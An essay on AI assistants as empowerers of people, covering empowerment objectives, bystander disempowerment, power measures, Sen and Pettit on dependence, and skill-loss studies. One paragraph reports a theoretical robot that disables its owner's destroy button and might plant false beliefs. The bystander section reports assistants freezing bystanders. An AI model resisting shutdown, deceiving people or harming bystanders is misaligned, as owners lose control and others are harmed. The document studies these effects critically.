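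Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed in *AvE* that assistants increase a person's control over her surroundings, known as empowerment, instead of guessing her goal. Empowerment takes too long to compute exactly in most settings, so they used a simpler proxy and tested it with people doing a difficult simulated remote-control task. Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues later built an assistant that increases the number of choices open to another agent. Their calculation is simpler because it needs only the agent's states, not its actions.

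*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), by Vivek Myers and colleagues, objects that Du's stand-in measures how widely outcomes vary when a person acts at random, and that increasing this variation may not help her get what she wants. They instead measure the information carried by the actions she tends to take, which they call effective empowerment. Their assistant did better than earlier ones in grids full of obstacles, and their method also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

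Effective empowerment is easier to estimate than the original measure, but unlike the original, it doesn't measure what a person could do. If the only outcome considered each day is whether they eat, the woman who fasts has 1 bit of empowerment on the original measure, because she could eat or not, and the man who starves has none. But if she keeps strictly to her fast, an observer can predict the result without seeing what she does, so her effective empowerment over food is also zero, even though she could eat and he could not.

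Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough period, raising effective empowerment guarantees a person a minimum average level of success in getting what she wants. The proof assumes that her possible goals are spread evenly over all the states of the world and that she can eventually reach any of them. An even spread of goals is much like the assumption, familiar from ranking sets of options, that every order of preference is equally likely. It suits a robot that knows nothing about people, but a kitchen robot can safely assume that its owner is more interested in having dinner than in rearranging the chairs in an unusual way, and it would help her more if it used that knowledge.

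### A coding assistant that stops early

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. These models often write a long passage that starts well but then goes wrong, and the programmer has to find and fix the error.

Ellis and colleagues reason that programmers exert little influence when they type routine code, because that code is predictable, so an assistant should write it for them and stop where they have a real decision to make. To train such an assistant, they took existing programs, cut each at a random point, and used a language model to estimate how likely the next stretch of text was. They kept the longest continuation whose estimated likelihood stayed above a threshold, and trained the assistant to produce that text and then stop. This method doesn't require anyone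 to rate the assistant's suggestions.

They tested the method on 554 competitive programming problems, with another language model playing the programmer. Some comparison assistants had no extra training, while others had been trained to continue programs for a fixed or random length, regardless of how predictable the text was. With the new assistant, the simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192 per cent higher than with one of these trained baselines, or nearly three times as high.

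Eighteen people then tried the new assistant and an untrained one limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion, without knowing which was which:

| | Empowerment assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggestions per person** | about 208 | about 333 |
| **Average length of a suggestion** | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| **Suggestions accepted** | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| **Characters deleted per accepted suggestion** | 9.56 | 12.91 |

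Of the 18 participants, 14 (78 per cent) said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more. If people had no preference, 14 or more would choose it only about 1.5 per cent of the time. A smaller majority, 61 per cent, found its suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily be due to chance.

The study gives good evidence that programmers like an assistant that interrupts less and leaves more to them. It is weaker evidence for empowerment itself, because the untrained assistant's suggestions were almost twice as long, and participants might have liked any assistant that made fewer and shorter suggestions. The cut-off for making a suggestion was also much lower in the user study than in the simulations. By Ellis and colleagues' formula, a whole suggestion had to be about 80 per cent likely in the simulations but only about 6 per cent likely in the user study, so the assistant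 there could suggest code that was far from obvious.

The assistant also probably doesn't expand anyone's options. It writes what the programmer would probably have written, so she gets to the choices she cares about sooner. The researchers judge the assistant mainly by achievements, such as how many problems the simulated programmer solves.

### When helping one person disempowers another

An assistant that manages one person's diary can increase her options by reserving every good meeting room, which leaves her colleagues with nowhere good to meet. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in simulated worlds of 25 squares. Each world contains a user, a bystander and an assistant, with walls and boxes that block the way. The user and the bystander each head for a goal, and when one reaches it, a new goal appears elsewhere.

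The researchers trained assistants either to raise the user's effective empowerment or to infer her current goal and help her reach it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if her effective empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each level of the assistant's abilities. The table shows how often the bystander was disempowered.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
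|---|---|---|
| **Push boxes next to it** | 43% | 49% |
| **Push and pull boxes next to it** | 56% | 61% |
| **Move any box** | 31% | 58% |
| **Move any box and freeze the bystander** | 27% | 96% |

Any drop in the bystander's empowerment, however small, meets the definition, so the table shows how often bystanders lost control, not how much. An assistant that affected the bystander only by accident might score near a half, which makes the last row the most informative. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant trying to advance the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes her to stop it. Assistants trained on empowerment had less reason to do so, because the calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random. Their better record may come from that modelling choice rather than from anything in the idea of empowerment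 that protects bystanders.

Other bystanders were left worse off even though the assistant did not interfere with them. In one layout, the bystander started trapped behind a box in a corner. The assistant could have moved the box, but the user's goal never appeared in that corner, so freeing the bystander would not have served the assistant's objective.

An obvious remedy is to train the assistant on the sum of the two people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where an assistant trained on the user's empowerment alone had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached her own goals less often, as we should expect when people need the same space. The experiment can't determine how much the user should give up, and weighting the two people equally is only one option.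 The bystanders in these layouts also never adapted to what the assistant did, whereas real colleagues would if they kept finding the rooms taken.

### Power as the ability to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, take Sen's approach as their inspiration and build a different measure. For each goal a person might have, they estimate the probability that she would achieve it if she tried, reduced a little for delay. They allow for her mistakes and for what she expects other people to do. If C(g) is the result for goal g, her power in bits is

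I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

where the sum covers all her possible goals. Someone who can be sure of any one of four goals has 2 bits, as with ordinary empowerment. But squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. Someone with an even chance at each of eight goals has only log₂(8 × 0.25) = 1 bit, so she has less power than the person with four certain ones. Wolff and de-Shalit value security for similar reasons, although they would resist putting it into a single number.

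Allowing for people's mistakes changes how many options a robot should offer. Suppose a person is seven times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular alternative. With two options she gets the one she wants 88 per cent of the time, with six 58 per cent, and with twenty 27 per cent. On Heitzig and Potham's measure these menus score about 0.6, 1.0 and 0.5 bits. Six is the best number, whereas a robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would keep adding options. A robot using their measure would also ask for confirmation before acting. In one example, where a person gives the wrong command one time in ten, it asks her to confirm once and then obeys.

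To combine people's power, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives far more weight to those with little. In its simplest version, a group's power is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−I)

where the sum covers everyone in the group. If two people have 2 bits each, P is 1. If one of them falls to 1 bit, P is below 1 no matter how much the other gains. A robot with this objective could not justify freezing a bystander by pointing to a large benefit for its user, whereas a robot that added up the two people's empowerment could. The protection covers only the people whom the designers tell the robot to count.

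Some of the predicted behaviour is worrying. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot whose owner might pause or destroy it. In most versions of the example, the robot leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destroying it would end its help for good. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would leave them able to achieve less, which London and Heidari would count as deception. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such effects are undesirable, since the robot produces them only when they increase human power by their formula's measure. But they say the formula almost certainly misses important aspects of power, so they would not have the robot maximise it fully. An owner who can no longer get rid of her robot has lost one of those aspects, because however many goals it helps her reach, she depends on its continuing to help, like the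 patients in Pettit's example whose hospitals depend on a ruler's goodwill.

The measure also leaves open which goals to include. It treats every goal on the list alike, so if the list has one entry for voting and fifty for drinking tea from different mugs, drinking tea will count for more than voting. Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could draw the goals from what language models have learnt about people in general. They also suggest a compromise in which the robot gradually learns what a person cares about and gives those goals more weight. This would make the tea goals less important, but the robot would again depend on guesses about what the person cares about, which the approach was meant to avoid.

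So far the evidence comes from proofs about very simple situations and a learning experiment in a grid world, reported in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). That paper also calls for tests with real people in larger settings.

### Aiming at outcomes instead

Most methods for building assistants aim at an outcome. In an assistance game, for example, a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences, which it must learn from her behaviour. Other systems learn from people's ratings of their answers, and a health app might aim directly at getting its users to walk further.

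Household robots with different aims would treat the woman who fasts differently. One that aims at nourishment has a reason to keep pressing her to eat. One that infers her goal from her behaviour may notice that she never touches the food and stop buying any. She would go on eating nothing, as the robot predicted, but she would no longer be fasting, because she would have no food to refuse. A robot that aims at empowerment in the original sense would keep the larder full, but it might also fill her spare room with equipment she will never use.

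Another problem with an assistant that aims for good ratings or high reported well-being is that it can raise them without improving the person's life. Ellis and colleagues give the risk of manipulation as one reason to look for alternatives to training on human feedback. Aiming to expand a person's options instead removes the incentive to win her approval, but it can create other reasons to mislead her, as Heitzig and Potham's robot shows.

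Outcomes are often the right target when the user has chosen them. Someone who asks an assistant to book the cheapest train wants a ticket, and listing forty departures would only delay her. A man who asks for reminders to take his pills has given the assistant the goal of getting him to take them. In both cases the assistant aims at a functioning without deciding for anyone what is good for them. It becomes paternalistic if it keeps pursuing an outcome after the user has changed her mind, or pursues others she never asked for.

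The same distinction matters in tests of how well assistants support people's agency. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes a test of whether an assistant encourages learning. A simulated user, typically a student, asks for guidance on a question, such as why a statistical model fits its data too closely, without being given the answer. The assistant scores well if it explains what she needs to know and leaves the last step to her. Withholding the answer follows the student's instructions because she has chosen to learn, but the same reply would override the instructions of an engineer who asked for the answer because she needed it before a meeting.

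The test also shows why no single rule about when to stop will suit everyone. The coding assistant that Ellis and colleagues trained completes whatever is predictable. This saves an experienced programmer time, but a student may need to practise the predictable parts. An assistant that serves both has to find out which it is helping, most simply by asking.

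## Whether abilities that depend on an AI belong to the person

A student who lets an assistant write the predictable parts of her programs may finish the course unable to write them herself. She can then produce working software only with the assistant. Whether programming is one of her capabilities depends partly on how one settles an older dispute about people who can do something only because others help them.

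### Volunteers, servants and machines

Sen replied to Pettit in 2001 with an example that he repeats in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). A disabled woman can't leave her house by herself. Sen compares three situations she might be in:

| Who helps her | Can she go out whenever she wants? | Could the helpers refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | No | There are none |
| **Volunteers who always come** | Yes | Yes |
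| **Well-paid servants who have to obey** | Yes | No |

Sen holds that she has the capability to go out in both the second and third rows. On Pettit's view, she is free only with the servants, because an ability that depends on other people's favour isn't freedom.

Pettit and Sen agree that a prisoner doesn't become free by coming to like prison, and that freedom therefore requires that he could have left if he had wanted to. Pettit thinks the same reasoning applies to favours. If a woman's helpers take her out only when she flatters them, she doesn't become free by learning to enjoy flattering them.

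A capability theorist can explain what is wrong in that case without using Pettit's argument. The woman can go out and flatter her helpers, or stay in and speak her mind, but she can't go out and speak her mind, so her capability set is smaller than it would be with servants. The two views differ when the volunteers are so good-natured that they would come whatever she said. She can then go out and still speak her mind, so Sen finds no loss of capability. Pettit still objects, because the volunteers could stop whenever they liked.

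Mozaffar Qizilbash, in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, suggests that capability theorists might be able to distinguish the volunteers from the servants after all. Self-respect is also a functioning, and if the woman's self-respect requires that she not rely on volunteers, she can have it only with the servants. But this depends on the person. Someone else might be happy to take a neighbour's arm and embarrassed to employ a servant.

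Sen's main objection is that Pettit puts the woman with volunteers in the same category as the woman with nobody. He extends this to helpers provided by social security, who on Pettit's view, he says, could make no difference to a disabled person's freedom. The objection is fair about volunteers but less so about social security. Pettit thinks police protection can make people free from street crime, even though they don't protect themselves, provided the police would have to change if they ignored what citizens want. Likewise, a woman who can take the authorities to court when no helper comes isn't relying on a favour.

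Sen and Pettit agree on more than their definitions suggest. Pettit says people who live off a generous ruler are much better off than they were before, and Sen says the woman with servants is free in a way that the woman with volunteers isn't. They differ over how much help it is worth giving up to avoid depending on favours. Pettit thinks we should not readily give up capabilities, in his demanding sense, for better prospects of functioning, and perhaps never in normal circumstances. Suppose a council could pay for a helper under the woman's orders three days a week or organise volunteers for all seven. On the strict version of Pettit's view, the council should pay for the helper. Sen treats being able to do something and not depending on favours to do it as separate freedoms that both matter, so he can first ask whether she needs to get to a hospital every day.

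Many disabled people could not afford servants. Sen cites a British study by Wiebke Kuklys in which 17.9 per cent of people lived in families below the poverty line. For people in families with a disabled member, the figure was 23.1 per cent, and it rose to 47.4 per cent when Kuklys allowed for the extra income such families need because of the disability.

Begon agrees with Pettit about the volunteers, since their goodwill may run out, and adds in a footnote that machines could do the servants' work if we have ethical worries about employing servants. A machine might also be cheaper. But the servants in Sen's example have to obey the woman, whereas other people may also be able to control a machine. Suppose a robot helps her down the steps and drives her wherever she asks. If she owns it outright and it works offline, she is as free as she would be with servants. If the manufacturer can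 disable it remotely, she can go out only as long as the manufacturer allows it, and she also needs her son's permission if he knows a code that stops it.

A robot can also break down. If it fails one day in twenty, she will be stuck at home about 18 days a year, possibly more often than with reliable volunteers. That makes her mobility less secure, but Pettit's objection doesn't apply because nobody has decided that she should stay in.

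The robot's user also needs to be able to switch it off herself. Pettit considers whether people could do without the freedom to decline benefits as long as nobody could take those benefits away. He doubts that people could have that security without the freedom, because whoever can stop them from declining a benefit can presumably also stop them from getting it. Machines may be an exception, since a device that feeds someone three meals a day on a fixed program, with no operator and no off switch, gives nobody the power to withhold her meals. She still couldn't fast, so the freedom to decline needs a separate defence.

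### Abilities held through other people

Nussbaum's distinction between internal and combined capabilities, which Robeyns (2014) takes up in *Unpacking functionings and capabilities*, helps to describe what an assistant gives its user. A man who knows no Spanish but uses an assistant to write to his landlord in Madrid has the combined capability to correspond in Spanish as long as he has the assistant. His internal capabilities, or trained powers, are limited to knowing what he wants to tell the landlord and how to use the assistant. If he loses the assistant, he can no longer write the letters, although his internal capabilities are unchanged.

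Foster and Handy's *External Capabilities* (2008) defines external capabilities as abilities to function that a person has through a direct relationship with someone else. In its main example, a farmer with an internet connection looks up crop prices and tells his friend next door, who can then also bargain for a better price. The friend's ability depends on the farmer's willingness to share. If the two grow different crops, the farmer has to look up prices that are of no use to him.

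Foster and Handy find the same pattern in proximate literacy, which Foster and Basu had studied earlier. Someone who can't read may still learn from a clinic's leaflet if a relative reads it to her. Similarly, an immigrant family may manage in a new country because a child has learnt the language at school. These abilities are real, but they are less reliable than a person's own because the helper may be out, and their quality depends on how well the helper reads or translates.

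Foster and Handy think that having a helper can make a person either more or less likely to learn to do the thing herself. An illiterate man whose daughter reads for him can get by while he takes a literacy course, or he may never enrol because he doesn't feel the need. Sometimes the person learns from the help itself. A mother who shows her children how to stay clean keeps them healthy now and leaves them able to look after themselves later.

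Strictly speaking, an AI assistant doesn't provide an external capability, because it isn't a person. Foster and Handy count the first farmer's internet access as his own capability or as one that society provides, and a man who subscribes to an assistant is in much the same position. But an internet company can cut off the farmer's access, just as the farmer can stop telling his neighbour the prices. To find out how far someone can rely on an ability, it is more useful to ask who could end it, what he could use instead, and whether he is learning anything while he has it than to ask whether it is external.

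### Spectacles, a guide, a library and an assistant

These questions have different answers for different kinds of help:

| | Who can end access? | Is there a substitute? | What does use do to skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spectacles** | Hardly anyone, once she owns them | Another pair | Very little |
| **A guide in a strange city** | The guide | Another guide, or a map | She may learn the streets or just follow |
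| **A public library** | The council, which voters can remove | Other libraries, bookshops, friends' books | Reading usually improves it |
| **An AI assistant run by a company** | The company | Often another assistant, if it does the job as well | Depends on whether it replaces her practice |

A woman who needs glasses to read still has the capability to read. She depends on the glasses and on the optician who made them, but the optician can't later take them away. So depending on a tool doesn't by itself make an ability any less hers. Even if both gave identical answers, an AI model that runs on her own computer would be much more like the glasses than one that a company runs for her, because the company could withdraw it.

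Substitutes protect her only if they don't all fail together. If each of three assistants has an independent 10 per cent chance of disappearing within a year, her chance of losing all three is 0.1 per cent. But if all three products use the same underlying model, and the 10 per cent is the chance that its owner withdraws it, her chance of losing all three is 10 per cent, the same as if she had only one.

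The last column is the hardest to fill in for an AI assistant, because two people can use the same assistant in opposite ways. Researchers can find out how the assistant has affected someone's skill by testing that person without it.

### What people can do when the assistant is gone

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 124 American graduates solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in the order that satisfied five clues. They worked alone at first, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, and then alone again. One group never had any help. The other two could take hints, each of which revealed the correct place of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each hint reduced the score by 0.1 of a point in one group and 0.18 in the other. The "AI" that gave the hints was a simulation that was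 always right and used no language model.

| | No hints | Dearer hints | Cheaper hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 42 | 39 | 43 |
| **Average number of hints requested** | none | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| **Gain in correct objects per minute, from first phase to last** | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| **Seconds per puzzle in the last phase** | 92 | 87 | 112 |

People with cheap hints improved about two thirds as much as people with no hints. Wu and colleagues assigned the groups at random, so this comparison could show that the hints caused the difference, but the evidence is weak. A gap at least this large, in either direction, would turn up about one time in five even if hints had no effect. There is better evidence that people with cheap hints took longer per puzzle. They could still solve the puzzles, since all three groups ended up about equally accurate.

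All three groups improved on average, so the experiment gives no evidence that hints destroyed a skill people already had. At most, people learnt less than they would have by themselves. The experiment lasted only about an hour, so it can't show what happens to a doctor or a pilot who has used an assistant for years.

How people used the hints may matter more than how many they bought. In a statistical model that allowed for initial ability, people who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for a hint improved more, while the number of hints made no difference. But participants chose how long to try first, so the more persistent ones may have been people who would have learnt faster anyway.

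Wu and colleagues also found that people's performance with hints was a misleading guide to what they could do later. When the researchers predicted scores in the last phase from scores in the middle one, they overestimated people who had used hints by an average of 0.22 correct objects per minute and underestimated the rest by 0.15. An employer who sees only a job applicant's assisted work could overestimate the applicant in the same way.

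Studies of more realistic tasks have found broadly similar results. According to Wu and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin's research on programming shows that AI assistance can weaken people's understanding of concepts and their ability to read and debug code, though some people who stay mentally engaged while using it still learn. Wu and colleagues also report that, in a study of mathematics and reading by Liu and colleagues, AI help improved people's immediate results but made them less persistent and worse at working alone later. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that generative AI without guardrails can harm learning in high school mathematics. In chess, the effect depended on whether the assistant told players what to do or directed their attention to something.

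According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), experiments like these have repeatedly found that AI help can improve people's performance at the time while leaving their later unassisted ability the same or worse, and that much depends on how the help works. These results don't prove that AI is eroding skills across society, because experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, and companies' usage records cover millions of conversations without showing what anyone learnt.

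Competitions that ban AI can fill some of this gap, because they test large numbers of people who may have used it elsewhere. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't enforce any limit on AI, so someone who uses AI to add to her practice and someone who uses it to avoid practising can submit equally good programs. Yao linked the users to two international competitions that prohibit AI and supervise entrants in person. The results fit the idea that the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to add to their practice and exclude those who use it to replace practice. But keen programmers may be more likely both to practise properly and to qualify, whatever AI does to their skill.

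People may still gain more from an assistant than they lose. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, reports a survey of 331 software developers at Microsoft about what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before. Familiar work done faster accounted for 45 per cent, and work previously beyond their reach for 36.9 per cent. These figures are self-reported, and nobody tested how much of the new work the developers could have done without AI. On Sen's view, though, someone who can now build something she couldn't build last year has gained a capability for as long as she has the tool.

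### What a provider can ask for

When an AI assistant is withdrawn, its user loses more money if she has lost the skill it replaced. Salma translates documents for £20 a page. She manages six pages a day alone and ten with an assistant, so she would pay up to £80 a day to keep it. Her skills then decline until she could manage only four pages alone, and she would now pay up to £120 a day, although the assistant hasn't improved. If a rival offers an assistant with which she could do nine pages, her current provider can charge at most £20 a day more than the rival.

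Relying on the assistant may still be sensible. If it costs £5 a day, Salma earns £195 a day after paying for it, compared with £120 if she works alone. Over 200 working days, she earns an extra £15,000. If the company then withdraws the assistant and she can do only four pages a day, she earns £40 a day less than if she had never used it. It would take 375 working days to cancel out her gain, and she would probably recover her speed much sooner.

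These sums leave out what the provider can get from Salma without ever withdrawing anything. In one version of Pettit's story about the generous ruler, his subjects learn to keep their clinics and schools by fawning on him and his family. They do well, but they seriously damage their standing as people. Salma doesn't need to flatter anyone, but if the company announces that it will keep copies of her clients' letters, she may agree to terms she would have refused when she could still do six pages a day.

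If the provider had to give six months' notice, she would have time to practise or find a replacement. A version of the model she could keep on her own computer would protect her better. She could also translate without help one day a week. If that kept her unaided output at six pages, she would translate four fewer pages a week and lose £80, less the £5 she saved on the assistant, which is a lot to give up if the assistant is unlikely to disappear.

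### The reply that everyone depends on others

An obvious reply is that nobody can do much alone. Parents usually can't set up a school for their children, and whether there is one nearby depends on national and local politics. Sen thinks it would be strange to deny that opening a school makes the children freer to get an education. He adds that complete independence from other people's help and goodwill is hard to achieve and sometimes isn't the most important goal. If we didn't count any ability that others could take away, most people would have very few capabilities.

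The reply answers the objection that an ability isn't real if it depends on an assistant, but it doesn't show that all dependence is alike. Pettit describes three ways governments may have to respect people's preferences even when those people do nothing. Officials may fear a public reaction, activists may press them on other people's behalf, and some rules make those in power suffer when the people under them do. If a council closes a good school, parents can protest and vote the council out. A person who uses an assistant has similar power over the company if many customers would leave with her, if consumer groups would take up her complaint, or if the law makes the company pay for suddenly withdrawing the service. Without any of these, her access is closer to a favour from the company, even if she pays a monthly fee.

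The reply also shows that people needn't preserve every skill that a machine can replace. Few of us could grow our own food, and a blind woman who uses an assistant to read her post loses no skill by doing so, because she couldn't read print unaided. She needs a reliable service that she controls and a second way to get her letters read.

The ability to judge whether the assistant has done the job properly is harder to give up safely. Choudhuri argues that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers have to keep closing the gap. A programmer who can't tell good code from bad can still get a payroll system by asking for one. But her capability to pay her staff correctly depends on the code being right, and she may not discover an error until somebody's wages are wrong.
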